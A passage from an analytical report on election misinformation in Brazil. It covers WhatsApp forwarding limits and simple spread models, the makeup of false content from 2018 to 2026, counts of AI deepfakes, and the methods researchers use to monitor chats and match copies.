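- If anyone has forwarded the message before, even once, only one of those chats can be a group.
- A user can forward a "frequently forwarded" message to only one chat at a time.

WhatsApp can enforce these rules even though messages are encrypted. According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up with every forward and does not record the author or previous senders. The app can therefore apply the limit without anyone at WhatsApp knowing what the message says, but this also means that it limits false rumours and flood warnings alike. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025), a study of Indian groups, says such limits work best if harmful messages spread in a recognisably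 different pattern from normal ones, and that whether they do is an open question.

Melo and colleagues tested the earlier forwarding limits of five, 20 and 256 chats in a simulation on their map of groups. They used a model from epidemiology that puts each person in one of three states. Susceptible people have not seen the message, exposed people have seen it but not shared it, and infected people have shared it. The simulation starts with one random person who shares the message with some of their groups, up to the forwarding limit. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed, and each of them then has some probability of sharing it in turn. The process repeats until the message stops spreading or everyone has shared it.

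A limit of five slowed the spread by a factor of about ten, according to the paper's results, or by up to a hundred compared with the limit of 256, according to its conclusion. A highly shareable message could still reach the whole network. When the researchers used the actual timing of image posts and a sharing probability of 10%, a message reached around half of the Brazilian users in about two days, even with the limit of five.

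That second finding depends partly on an assumption in the model. In the basic version, users never lose interest, so someone who ignores a message today may still share it later. Almost any message therefore spreads everywhere eventually, and a limit can only delay it. The researchers also ran a version in which messages expire. Delay could matter more there, because a message that spreads slowly enough expires before it reaches many people, but one that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of the users. The researchers did not test the rules from 2020 onward, which are much stricter for messages already in circulation.

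There is less evidence on how the limits work in practice. WhatsApp says that its first limits reduced the total number of forwards by 25% worldwide. The cap fell much more sharply, from 256 chats to 20 or five, so either most users must already have been forwarding to only a few chats at a time, or they got round the cap by forwarding repeatedly. The figure covers all forwards, including jokes and prayers, so it does not show what happened to political rumours. Daniels of WhatsApp acknowledged in 2018 that content could still go viral with the limits in place.

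People can also avoid the forwarding counter. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) found that 59% of the duplicated content that should have carried the "forwarded many times" label did not have it. One likely reason is that the app treats a picture that has been saved and reposted, or a text that has been copied and pasted, as a new message. Organised senders seem to do this a lot. *From Fake News to Real Protests* (Kansaon, Melo and colleagues, 2025) looked for coordinated accounts in 13 million messages sent in 1,444 Brazilian political groups between July 2022 and January 2023, and concluded that abuse continued despite the limits. According to notes on that study on the researcher Fabio Giglietto's website, users sent 58.9% of the coordinated messages directly, without forwarding them.

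WhatsApp also delayed the launch of its Communities feature in Brazil until after the unusually tense 2022 election. Communities let an administrator bring several groups together and send an announcement to all of them, potentially reaching 5,000 people, about as many as 20 full groups could hold in 2018. Regattieri and Salles attribute the delay partly to WhatsApp's cooperation with the TSE. They don't estimate the delay's effect, which would be hard to measure because Telegram offered much larger audiences throughout the campaign. By the 2024 municipal elections, Communities was available to anyone.

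### When a message takes off and when it dies out

A simple formula shows what forwarding limits can achieve and what they cannot. Let q be the share of readers who forward a message, c the number of chats each of them forwards it to, and m the number of new readers in each of those chats. The average number of new readers that each reader produces is then

R = q × c × m

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose one reader in 200 forwards a message (q = 0.5%) and each chat contains 100 people who have not seen it (m = 100). If everyone who forwards it sends it to five chats, each reader leads to an average of R = 0.005 × 5 × 100 = 2.5 new readers. A thousand readers lead to 2,500 more, who lead to 6,250 more, and the audience keeps growing until the message runs out of new people to reach. If everyone can send it to only one chat, R = 0.5. A thousand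 readers then lead to 500 more, then 250, then 125, until the message stops spreading.

If each reader passes a message on to an average of R new readers, and R is below 1, a message first seen by S people reaches about S/(1 − R) people in total. With R = 0.5, a message first seen by 1,000 people reaches about 2,000, including the first 1,000.

The actual rules are looser, because the first forward of a new message can go to five groups. In the example, 1,000 first readers would bring in 2,500 more this way. After that, each person could forward the message to one group and four individual chats, which gives R = 0.005 × (100 + 4) = 0.52 and a total of about 6,200 readers. The message still dies out, almost entirely because of the one-group limit, since the four individual chats add only four readers to the group's 100.

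In both versions, the total number of readers is proportional to S, the number of first readers, so ten separate messages with 1,000 first readers each get ten times the reach of one. A forwarding limit can therefore keep a single rumour from spreading uncontrollably, but it doesn't limit how many rumours people start. In 2018, a volunteer who belonged to 20 groups might have had one good video to post in a day. With AI, the same volunteer could have ten, without needing more phone numbers or accounts, and each video would start with its forwarding counter at zero.

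Ten times as many messages would probably not bring ten times the reach, because readers have limited time. If the ten messages compete for the same forwards, each gets a tenth of them and q falls to 0.05%. In the version with one chat per forward, R then falls to 0.05 and each message reaches about 1,050 people. Together the ten reach about 10,500, a little over five times the 2,000 reached by one message on its own, and nearly all of them are first readers. Many would also be the same people seeing several messages, so the number of different voters reached could end up barely growing.

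AI might do more by raising q. Reach is very sensitive to q when R is close to 1. With one chat and 100 new readers, raising q from 0.5% to 0.9% increases the total from 2,000 to 10,000, and at 1% the message no longer dies out. A campaign that used AI to test many versions of a story and keep the one people forwarded most could gain more from that than from volume. Larger groups also raise R. If the fourfold rise in WhatsApp's maximum group size had also quadrupled m, R in the one-chat case would be 2 instead of 0.5. The actual increase in m will have been smaller, since many groups are far from full and people in big groups skip more messages, but larger groups still counteract the forwarding limits.

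The formula treats all readers as alike, although a few people do much of the posting. Groups also share members, so later chats contain fewer new readers than earlier ones and growth slows sooner than the formula implies. But the limits apply to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can forward the message again to another chat. A message can also move to TikTok or Telegram and come back with a new set of first readers. The formula also counts everyone who receives a message, whether or not they open it or believe it.

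The largest gap in the forwarding limits is direct posting, which made up more than half of coordinated messages in 2022, according to a second-hand figure. A sender who posts the same text as a new message in 100 groups has not forwarded anything, so the limits never apply, and only the risk of an account ban deters the sender.

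## What the false content consists of and how much is made with AI

The false messages that spread through Brazilian chats in 2018 took little skill or money to make. One of the largest collections comes from Comprova, a project in which 24 newsrooms checked election rumours together. In 12 weeks, the public sent 105,078 messages to its tipline, a WhatsApp number for reporting suspicious content. In *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, Burgos describes the message that would best represent them all. It would pair a real picture of voting machines, presented as proof of fraud against Bolsonaro, with a short text that mixed true and false misdeeds of the PT and urged everyone to share it.

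### Real pictures with false captions

Images made up a large portion of what people sent to Comprova, and most were real photographs with partisan captions. One showed an arrested criminal gang, with a baseless claim that the gang's stolen money was meant for Haddad's campaign. A set of official pictures showed PT members meeting election observers from the Organization of American States, and the caption called the meeting secret and said its purpose was to rig the vote. In both cases, whoever wrote the caption did not have to make an image, because someone else had already taken and published the photograph.

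Some items were entirely invented, but by simple means. People sent Comprova one screenshot 663 times, showing a made-up WhatsApp conversation in which Haddad and a former president of Petrobras, the state oil company, planned attacks on Bolsonaro with the newspaper Folha. Comprova received the most common text 541 times, in identical words. It accused the electoral authority of inflating the number of null and absentee votes and ended with a chain-letter plea to forward it to 20 contacts within a minute.

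Audio was also popular. People sent 30 viral recordings to the tipline a total of 1,642 times, and two thirds of the most viral ones alleged electoral fraud. Not all the false content favoured Bolsonaro, as four of the most popular recordings, including the second most shared, claimed that he had staged his own stabbing during the campaign.

The people behind these stories were already adapting them to several formats. One rumour was that Haddad and his running mate would have actors in Bolsonaro T-shirts pretend to beat them up. Comprova received it 217 times in one version and 445 times as a video with the same script. A language model and a video generator can now convert a story like this in minutes.

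Comprova's collection contains what people doubted enough to report, which may differ from what they received. It included few classic memes, possibly because jokes and slogans often contain no claim a journalist could check. None of the 200 most shared images concerned gender, abortion or gun laws, although a story that Haddad had given children "erotic baby bottles" became one of the best-known falsehoods of the campaign. Burgos suggests that people who wrote to Comprova may have thought such stories too silly to report, or that the stories stayed among voters who never used the tipline. Researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais found similar themes in messages they collected from public groups, so the tipline is not the only evidence for the general picture.

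Politicians' statements seem to have moved in the same direction. In July 2026, the Brazilian fact-checking agency Agência Lupa published a report on electoral falsehoods from 2016 to 2026. Of the politicians' statements Lupa checked over five election cycles, 34% were entirely true, O Popular reported. About 60% contained some distortion (César, 2026, *60% das falas de políticos checadas mostram algum grau de distorção*). Lupa thinks omissions, exaggerations, selective cuts and bad comparisons, which all start from something true, have replaced outright invention.

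Fact-checkers choose statements that sound doubtful, so the 34% figure doesn't measure how much of everything politicians say is true. The change in method is more informative than the percentage. It makes sense because a politician who exaggerates a real statistic can defend the number when challenged, while a fact-checker needs several paragraphs to explain what is wrong with it. Neither an exaggerated statistic nor a photograph with a false caption requires generative AI. These methods already cost almost nothing, so people who want to mislead voters will use AI mainly when no real picture or recording suits their claim.

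### The first counts of AI content

The first detailed count comes from Brazil's municipal elections of October 2024. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for political deepfakes from 1 May to 27 October. DFRLab's *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* lists 78 confirmed or alleged cases in 67 cities, about one in 80 of the 5,568 municipalities that voted.

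Of the 78 cases, 48 were videos, 17 were audio clips and six were images. The original format of the other seven was unclear. The most common purpose, in 27 cases, was to show a candidate committing or admitting to a crime or other misconduct, often in a supposed leak. Ten cases imitated journalists or news programmes. In Igarapé do Meio, a town in Maranhão state, someone altered a real television report about financial crimes in three other towns so that it accused the local government of fraud. Five female candidates were reported as targets of fake sexual images.

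WhatsApp was the main platform in 25 cases, Instagram in 13, and TikTok, X or YouTube in a combined six. DFRLab's figures don't list a main platform for the remaining 34. Among the cases with a known main platform, more than half circulated mainly on WhatsApp.

DFRLab looked for deepfakes by searching websites, social media and 290 public WhatsApp groups for the Portuguese words for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence", because makers of deepfakes do not announce them and no reliable method exists for finding synthetic content across platforms. This search misses any fake that nobody recognised and can include content wrongly called a deepfake. In Gravataí, in southern Brazil, a judge ordered a candidate to remove a "deepfake" of two opponents dressed as clowns, but a second judge ruled that it was a crude photo montage. In Fortaleza, a mayoral candidate, André Fernandes, said that a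 recording about buying votes through pastors imitated his voice. Comprova had experts and detection software examine it, with inconclusive results. The true number of AI fakes could be higher or lower than 78.

Lupa's annual figures cover all subjects, not only elections. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that AI-made falsehoods rose from 39 cases in 2024, or 4.6% of Lupa's checks, to 159 in 2025, or 25%. The number of cases quadrupled, while the share rose more than fivefold. The share grew faster because Lupa did fewer checks in 2025. The percentages imply about 640, down from about 850 in 2024. If Lupa had done as many checks as in 2024, the same 159 cases would have made up about 19% of them.

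The AI content also became more political. In 2024 people used AI mainly for fraud, for example to make a celebrity appear to advertise a fake website. The share of AI cases with an ideological slant rose from a third that year to almost 45% in 2025. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives about 13 political AI cases in 2024 and about 70 in 2025, a year without a national election. More than three quarters of the AI content in 2025 used the face or voice of a well-known person, most often Lula, Jair Bolsonaro or Justice Alexandre de Moraes.

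### The 2026 campaign

Lupa set up VigIA for the 2026 election to collect suspicious political posts and test them for AI. Researchers at the State University of Campinas ran each item through three detection tools and then judged the results themselves. *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026) reports that by 28 September, six days before the first round, VigIA had collected 1,941 items, analysed 972 and confirmed AI in 920. Of these 920, 554 were deepfakes, and only 371 carried a label saying that AI had made or altered them.

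The most common purpose was to promote a candidate (414 items, or 45%). About a quarter of items were attacks, and about another quarter were humour or satire. Lula appeared in 379 items and Flávio Bolsonaro in 190. In posts showing Lula, AI users mostly joked (39%) or attacked him (34%), whereas the largest group of posts showing Bolsonaro supported him (40%).

Official campaign accounts posted 24.5% of the items, so anonymous propagandists were not the only ones using AI. Campaign accounts posted only 29 of the 554 deepfakes, about 5%. The rest came from ordinary users, a group in which VigIA included anonymous accounts. Campaigns may have avoided deepfakes because the TSE can remove a candidate for using them to deceive voters, or they may have left them to supporters. The counts cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

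*Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports a total of 1,423 AI posts on the eve of the runoff, 54% of them unlabelled. That is about 500 more than in late September, but some of the increase probably came from the 969 items VigIA had not yet examined in September. The increase therefore does not measure how much new AI content appeared in those four weeks.

A second project, the Observatório IA nas Eleições, run by the Brazilian research organisations Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, covered the months before the official campaign. *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026) reports that the project examined 413 AI-made political posts from 1 January to 16 August and classified 250 (about 60%) as satire and 163 (about 40%) as disinformation. That is a much larger share of satire than VigIA found, but the two projects covered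 different periods and used different categories. VigIA put almost half of its items in a category for promotion. The Observatório had only two categories, satire and disinformation, so a video that flatters a candidate had no obvious place.

The deepfakes of 2026 repeated a few formulas. VigIA often found fake journalists reading out false news and fake celebrities declaring support for a candidate. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) also names false endorsements as the most frequent use of AI in the campaign, and some of these endorsements had millions of views. Both formulas rely on viewers' trust in a familiar face, as did some fake videos from 2024 in which William Bonner, Brazil's best-known news anchor, appeared to promote candidates for local office.

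A newer format showed unknown people, all generated by AI. In these TikTok videos, a reporter stopped people in the street and asked how they would vote. In one, several young people all chose Lula, giving reasons such as better opportunities or his humble origins. In another, an elderly woman chose Flávio Bolsonaro because Brazil needed renewal. By 24 August, the videos had 7.4 million views, according to the fact-checking agency Aos Fatos (Bortolon, *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok e põem em xeque*, 2026). TikTok had removed them by 7 September (la diaria, *Brasil*, 2026).

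Voters judge a race partly by the apparently independent opinions of people like themselves, and these videos imitate those opinions. Schroeder and colleagues expected swarms of AI accounts to create such a false consensus by taking part in discussions. Here a handful of scripted videos and TikTok's recommendation software did so more simply. The invented voters also fall outside the usual meaning of "deepfake" because they don't depict real people, though the definition Balduino gives for Brazil also covers realistic imitations of fictitious people.

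About 150 million people were eligible to vote in Brazil's 2024 elections, so the 7.4 million views amount to roughly one for every 20 voters. Some people will have watched several of the videos or the same one twice, and some viewers will have been too young to vote, so the share of voters who saw any of them was probably below 5%. It could be higher if copies spread widely elsewhere, for example in WhatsApp groups, where nobody counts views.

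Some people made political AI content to make money rather than to win votes. *Mulheres de IA na política* (Toledo, 2026) describes a network of fake profiles of AI-generated women that posted about Lula and Bolsonaro to attract men and then sell them intimate videos. The operators used politics only to find customers and had no reason to care which candidate won, but their posts would look like propaganda in a count of AI election content.

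Older methods also continued. *IA, religión y apuestas* (la diaria, 2026) lists videos taken out of context, forged headlines and stories reused from earlier campaigns among the falsehoods of 2026, as well as betting odds presented as opinion polls. Capoccia also reports false claims about the voting system, which dominated Comprova's tipline eight years earlier.

### Why the counts do not measure prevalence

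Prevalence is the share of all the content people receive that is of a given kind. None of the Brazilian counts measures it, because each project decided in advance what to look at:

| Source | Period | What was found | What brought an item into the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | May to October 2024 | 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes | Someone called it a deepfake or AI |
| Agência Brasil, on Lupa | 2025 | 159 AI falsehoods | Lupa chose to check it |
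| Balduino, on the Observatório | January to August 2026 | 413 AI posts | It was political AI content on social networks |
| The Rio Times, on VigIA | 16 August to 24 October 2026 | 1,423 AI posts | It looked suspicious |

VigIA confirmed AI in 95% of the items it analysed. This means that the people collecting posts were good at picking out ones that looked artificial, not that 95% of political posts in Brazil used AI. The collectors would have passed over an ordinary photograph with a false caption, the typical falsehood of 2018, and any AI image good enough to raise no suspicion.

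Counts of AI content vary widely with the method used. *Políticos e apoiadores postam mais de 400 conteúdos por dia* (Caniato, 2026) reports that the organisation Democracia em Xeque monitored politicians and their supporters and found that they posted more than 400 AI-made items a day. The PT and Flávio Bolsonaro's party, the PL, shared the most. VigIA's total works out at about 20 a day. Both figures may be right, because the periods differ and Democracia em Xeque counted even harmless AI content, but a reader who relied on only one could misjudge the amount of AI content by a factor of 20. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports a much lower count from a study by Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, which found at least 40 AI-made political items that went viral between February and June.

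Even Lupa's 25% needs correcting before it says anything about falsehoods in general. Let a be the true share of falsehoods that AI made, s the share among those that fact-checkers checked, and r how many times likelier they are to check an AI falsehood than another one. Then

a = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

If fact-checkers have no preference, r is 1 and the true share equals the observed 25%. If they are three times as likely to choose an AI item, because it is new and alarming, the true share is 10%. If they are ten times as likely, it is about 3%. The observed share can also be too low. If convincing AI fakes escape notice and are only half as likely to be checked, the true share is 40%.

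The rise from 2024 to 2025 is more reliable than either year's figure. AI's observed share of Brazil's falsehoods went from 4.6% to 25%. If the true share had stayed constant, fact-checkers' preference for AI items would have had to grow about sevenfold in a year. Their interest in AI certainly grew, but hardly by that much. AI therefore almost certainly accounted for a larger share of falsehoods in 2025 than in 2024, though the true share is unknown.

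AI falsehoods can account for a quarter of fact-checks and still be a tiny part of what people receive on their phones. In the public groups that Resende and colleagues studied in 2018, images that fact-checkers had found false made up about 1% of image posts. If that were still true and AI had made a quarter of those false images, one image post in 400 would be an AI falsehood. The real figure in 2026 could well be several times higher or lower, since fact-checkers never see most images and AI may have added to the total.

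Uneven access to platforms also distorts the counts. VigIA's first batch, from 16 to 26 August, contained 314 suspicious items from social networks and messaging apps. Facebook accounted for 202 and Instagram for 62, according to Agência Brasil's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026), so these two open platforms supplied at least 84% of the batch. Researchers can search Facebook but not a family's WhatsApp chat, so a fake that spread only in private would be counted only if a member of the chat reported it.

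WhatsApp's share of the misinformation in Lupa's records fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. Lupa warns that this does not mean there was less false content on WhatsApp, and thinks that falsehoods had spread across more platforms, including TikTok and its rival Kwai. If fact-checkers found 90 falsehoods on WhatsApp and 10 elsewhere in one year, then 90 on WhatsApp and 106 elsewhere in the next, WhatsApp's share would drop from 90% to 46% even though the number found there had not changed.

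The number of items Lupa checked from WhatsApp probably fell as well, from roughly 760 to 290 if the percentages refer to all its checks. There are at least three possible reasons. Less false content may have circulated on WhatsApp in a year without elections, fewer users may have reported what they received, or Lupa may have spent more time looking at video platforms. The last two would change the statistics without any change in the amount of false content voters received. DFRLab's finding that WhatsApp was the leading platform for deepfakes in 2024 is another reason not to conclude that the problem has moved elsewhere.

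The best estimate of how common AI content is on WhatsApp comes from India. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard (*Nature*, 2024) examined messages that users in Uttar Pradesh had donated from their own groups, and found that only about 1% of the viral messages were made with AI. Users donated what they had received, not what they found suspicious, so the sample avoids the main flaw of the Brazilian counts. However, it covers only viral messages and people willing to share their chats. It also predates the video generators of 2025 and 2026, so the Brazilian figure today is likely to be higher. Chats donated during a Brazilian campaign would be a better guide than even a large collection of suspicious posts.

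### Cases in other countries

Argentina had the clearest example of a deepfake timed to affect a vote. On the night before Buenos Aires elected its city legislature in May 2025, accounts on X posted a fake video of former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party had withdrawn its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and asking supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, President Milei's spokesman. The city's electoral tribunal ordered X to take the posts down, but campaigning had ended and the polls would open within hours. Adorni won with about 30% of the vote, and Lospennato came third with about 16%. The video cannot be shown to have caused any of that difference, though it might have mattered in a closer race.

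This trick is hard to do with a real picture and a false caption. A written rumour that Lospennato had withdrawn would have been easy to produce, but voters would have had reason to doubt it unless it came from the party's leader. AI made it possible to fake a video of the leader saying it. X also suited the people behind the video, who had only one night, because a claim spreads faster on an open platform with a large audience of journalists and activists than by forwarding from group to group.

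A widely reported deepfake from Mexico's 2024 campaign was an investment scam and did not try to influence votes. The video appeared in January and showed presidential candidate Claudia Sheinbaum promoting the scheme. She warned on her social media accounts that it was a fraud made with AI. It relied on a recognisable face, as did the celebrity scams that dominated Lupa's AI cases in Brazil that year.

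The 2025 campaign in Chile shows that the boundary of AI content can be unclear. In July, Evelyn Matthei, a candidate of the traditional right, accused supporters of José Antonio Kast of spreading manipulated videos that suggested she had Alzheimer's disease. Kast rejected the accusation. An editor can create that impression by slowing down real footage or stringing hesitations together, so the videos' purpose and their effect on Matthei would be the same with or without AI. Similarly, the Russian operators who wrote to schools in Peru posing as education officials needed a believable letter and a false identity, but no synthetic video.

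These cases became known because famous people complained about them, so they don't show how common AI fakes are in each country. As in the Brazilian material, the fakes that drew the most attention attributed invented statements to a real person, and they were exposed quickly when that person could deny them in public. A small-town councillor, or a voter who hears a fake recording in a closed group, doesn't have the benefit of such a quick public denial.

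### Open and promotional uses

Much political AI content is undisguised, although fear of deepfakes has encouraged people to look for hidden attacks. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. In Taiwan they spoke mainly to fact-checkers, officials and others who try to counter manipulation. In India they also spoke to influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make political AI content.

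Daepp and colleagues sort AI depictions of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the depiction promotes or attacks the politician. People usually imagine deepfakes as hidden and derogatory, like the altered news report in Igarapé do Meio, Brazil. When Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, posted AI videos of himself dancing to his campaign song, the use was obvious and promotional. The fake Bonner praising a candidate was also promotional, but the use of AI was hidden. A cartoonish video mocking Lula is derogatory, but viewers are unlikely to mistake it for a recording.

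The Indian creators said they wanted to persuade rather than deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Some of this may be self-serving, because a consultant who makes deceptive videos has little reason to tell a researcher. But the Brazilian counts, which don't depend on what creators say, also suggest this. VigIA found more promotion than attack, and the Observatório found more satire than disinformation.

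Most of VigIA's AI items in Brazil were deepfakes, and most had no label. A missing label does not prove an intention to deceive, since a viewer may see at once that a video is a joke. But even a clearly artificial cartoon can mislead once people forward it. A video that is obviously satire on a comedian's Instagram page may later reach a family group without the page's name, and a grandmother there may take it for news.

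Daepp and colleagues consider AI's efficiency a greater danger than its realism. The people they interviewed described using AI to reword the same message so that copies look independent, which the researchers call "AIPasta", and to tailor messages to narrow groups. Neither produces the strange faces or voices that lead people to report a post. The 1,423 items VigIA tested were images and videos, so they would not include reworded texts about electoral fraud, however many circulated. The largest unknown in this subject is how much of the text in Brazilian chats is written by AI, which existing counts do not estimate.

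### How far 2026 matched the earlier record

The 2018 experience suggested that AI would not greatly increase the number of falsehoods in circulation, because they were already cheap to make, real pictures were free, and the expense was in delivery. The 2026 campaign is consistent with this but does not prove it. Fact-checkers can examine only as many items as their staff can handle, so their totals would look much the same even if the number of falsehoods rose sharply. They would have missed almost all of a large increase in falsehoods in private chats.

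Their figures are better evidence of what the falsehoods consist of. AI accounted for a quarter of Lupa's checks within two years. Comprova's earlier collection was a poorer guide here. It might have led someone to expect that AI would remain rare, because a caption could already turn any photograph into propaganda. By the formula above, the true share could be well below a quarter, but the growth is too steep to be explained only by fact-checkers' curiosity about AI.

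People turned to AI even though false captions were easy to write, because AI can fabricate the recording itself. In 2018 people could misdescribe what a politician had done, but they could rarely produce a recording of him saying what they wanted. Deepfakes now provide such recordings of journalists, celebrities and party leaders, and invented voters on TikTok serve as ordinary witnesses whenever they are needed. Claims about electoral fraud depend less on AI, because a photograph of a voting machine or a real court order is enough for an audience that already expects cheating. Such claims still circulated in 2026 with material made without AI.

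By 2026, candidates were posting AI content under their own names, much of it praising themselves, and about a quarter of VigIA's items came from their accounts. This was also a surprise, because in 2018 the worry was about senders nobody could identify, and many forecasts about AI assumed only that those senders would get better tools. Because of the candidates' posts, AI content is far more common than a count of malicious deepfakes would suggest, and the average item is much less alarming.

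## Finding content in closed chats and telling whether AI made it

To count the AI-made messages in Brazilian chats, a researcher has to get hold of the messages and then work out whether a person or a machine made them. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the other. A fake recording may be crude enough for any expert to recognise, but no expert hears it if it stays in a family chat. Experts may also disagree about whether AI made a public TikTok video, even though they can all watch it.

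### Ways of seeing what circulates

The best-known system for monitoring public groups is the WhatsApp Monitor, built at the Federal University of Minas Gerais. As in the 2018 study of political images, researchers joined groups through invitation links. Software then grouped copies of the same image, video, recording or text and ranked them by how often they appeared, so journalists could search the ranking for rumours worth checking. The ranking misses family chats, and a falsehood ranks high only if many people post it in recognisably the same form.

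With a tipline, users send content to fact-checkers. According to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025), users get a verdict at once if the organisation has already checked the claim. Otherwise a fact-checker has to investigate, which generally took a couple of days in India. Shahi and Hale studied 580 text claims from 451 users, and in around 66% of cases the claim was out of scope or lacked enough information to debunk.

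Tiplines receive messages from private chats and can get them early. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of India's 2019 election in which popular content often reached tiplines before it spread in large public groups. But people may never send in a fake that convinces everyone who receives it, so better AI fakes could make the problem look less serious in tipline data.

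Telegram is much easier to study because it lets outside software download posts from public channels and groups. For *Brazilian Social Media Anti-vaccine Information Disorder Dataset*, Cardenuto, Monari and colleagues (2026) collected almost four million posts this way, dated January 2020 to June 2025, from 119 channels and groups. They began with channels already known for anti-vaccine content, searched for more by keyword, and added channels that Telegram recommended as similar. Their program saved each post with its view and forward counts, and kept updating these counts for up to a week after collection. The same method works for studying elections.

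Telegram limits how fast an account can download, and the program sometimes had to wait hours before continuing, so the collection took five months. During that time some channels disappeared, changed their names or went private, and Brazil's Supreme Court had already removed some posts for breaking the law. Researchers who start collecting late therefore miss some of the most extreme material. Starting from known channels captures an established community well but can miss a new one with no ties to it.

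Researchers probably give Telegram more weight than its audience justifies because its data is easier to collect. Of the five platforms named most often in Brazilian fact-checks about vaccines, only Telegram had terms that allowed Cardenuto and colleagues to collect data. They could not afford access to X.

Donated data, such as the messages from Uttar Pradesh, comes closest to showing what people receive. But the volunteers may differ from other voters, and people who spread propaganda for a living are unlikely to join. Donation also raises privacy concerns, because the other people in the chat have not volunteered. Hale and colleagues mention an Android app, WhatsViral, that turns content into short codes on the user's phone. Researchers can then tell that the same picture has reached many phones, but they cannot see the picture or examine it for signs of AI.

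### What the tiplines caught in 2022

The study by Hale and colleagues shows that what researchers find depends greatly on where they look. It covers 1 September to 15 November 2022, when three Brazilian fact-checking organisations ran tiplines and the TSE had a WhatsApp chatbot that also let people ask fact-checkers about the election. The tiplines received 49,422 submissions from 14,959 users, and the chatbot received 223,621 submissions.

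A small group of users did much of the reporting. Just over half of tipline users sent only one item, while the most active user sent 299. The top 5%, about 750 people, supplied 41% of the distinct items. Of the users who wrote more than once, 93% used only one of the three tiplines. In the Indian data, no user sent claims to more than one organisation. Each organisation therefore sees what its own audience sees, and all of them may miss a rumour that spreads among people who follow no fact-checker.

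The two services also received different material, although both ran on WhatsApp. Texts sent to the tiplines averaged 637 characters and were often forwarded chain messages, while those sent to the TSE's chatbot averaged 35 characters and resembled search queries. The largest group of chatbot texts, 7,211 messages, was about "ballot security", partly because the chatbot gave this as an example and people copied it. Someone who saw only the chatbot's data would conclude that Brazilians were worried about voting machines but wouldn't learn which story had worried them.

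Few items reached both the tiplines and the chatbot. Of the 8,389 videos that reached at least one, 1,533 (18%) reached both, compared with 1% of images and less than 0.01% of text claims.

Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate how many animals they have not caught, and the same method can roughly estimate how many videos neither service received. The tiplines and the chatbot each received around 16,000 video submissions. If they also received equal numbers of distinct videos, each would have had about 4,960, of which 1,533, or 31%, also reached the other service. If each service received a random sample of the videos in circulation, each received 31% of the total, which would be about 16,000 distinct videos. Together they would have received roughly half of these.

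That is probably too optimistic, because popular videos were more likely to reach both services, which raises the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The calculation also leaves out videos that nobody would think of reporting. Hale and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They found that the number of new text claims grew almost linearly as more users wrote in. If the tiplines had been receiving nearly all the claims in circulation, that growth would have leveled off.

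Comparing WhatsApp with open platforms was harder. Hale and colleagues collected 53.8 million original tweets and searched them for the four most common texts from the tiplines. One text claimed that dead people had voted for Lula in many cities, and 284 tweets repeated the story. The first report reached a tipline at 00:48 UTC on 4 October, two days after the first round, and the first matching tweet followed 40 minutes later. In the study of the word "patriotas", by contrast, activity rose on Twitter days before it rose on WhatsApp. The 40-minute gap is too short to establish where the rumour began, because people report a message some time after it is written.

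Another text, about supposed bribery at the TSE, reached the tiplines on 5 September and appeared in the Twitter data on 3 October. The Twitter collection only started on 20 September, so the text could have appeared there earlier. The versions also differed, as the WhatsApp text was a long list of accusations and most of the 23 matching tweets just repeated its catchphrase.

The researchers also compared videos from the tiplines with videos on Kwai and found 320 groups of ten or more matching videos. Of these groups, 49.7% contained only WhatsApp videos, 32.2% contained only Kwai videos, and about 18% contained both. The true overlap may be larger, because the researchers could find Kwai videos only by searching, and Kwai stopped returning results for "urnas" (ballot boxes) on 12 October and for "eleições" (elections) on 24 October. Before Kwai blocked "urnas", 15 of the 20 most viewed results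 for it were misleading or cast doubt on the election. Blocking these searches may have stopped some voters from seeing such videos, but it also made the videos harder for researchers to find.

These results limit what the 2026 counts of AI content can show about WhatsApp. VigIA's first batch came mostly from Facebook and Instagram. If falsehoods on WhatsApp differed from those on open platforms as much in 2026 as they did in 2022, even an accurate count on Facebook would be a poor estimate for WhatsApp.

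### How software recognises copies

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of submissions one by one, so they use software to group copies. For images, Hale and colleagues used PDQ, a method from Meta that reduces a picture to a coarse pattern of light and dark and records it as a string of 256 ones and zeros. Resizing or mildly compressing the picture changes only a few of these digits. The researchers treated two pictures as copies if at least 70% of the digits matched. Two unrelated pictures would match on about half by chance.

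A related method, TMK, compares videos by their frames and ignores the sound. It can find many copies of the same speech, but if some copies have a different soundtrack, it will probably group them with the original. This is a serious gap when the falsehood is in the voice, because somebody has to listen to the copies to find it.

For text, the researchers used a language model that turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. They first removed capitals, punctuation and accents, which people often leave out in chats. The method can match two messages that share few words, but it works poorly when their lengths differ. Some WhatsApp texts ran to almost 4,000 characters, while a tweet could hold only 280. Automatic matches between them were so unreliable that the researchers had to add keywords and check by hand. Requests such as "please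 share this" also caused the software to group messages by their appeals instead of their claims.

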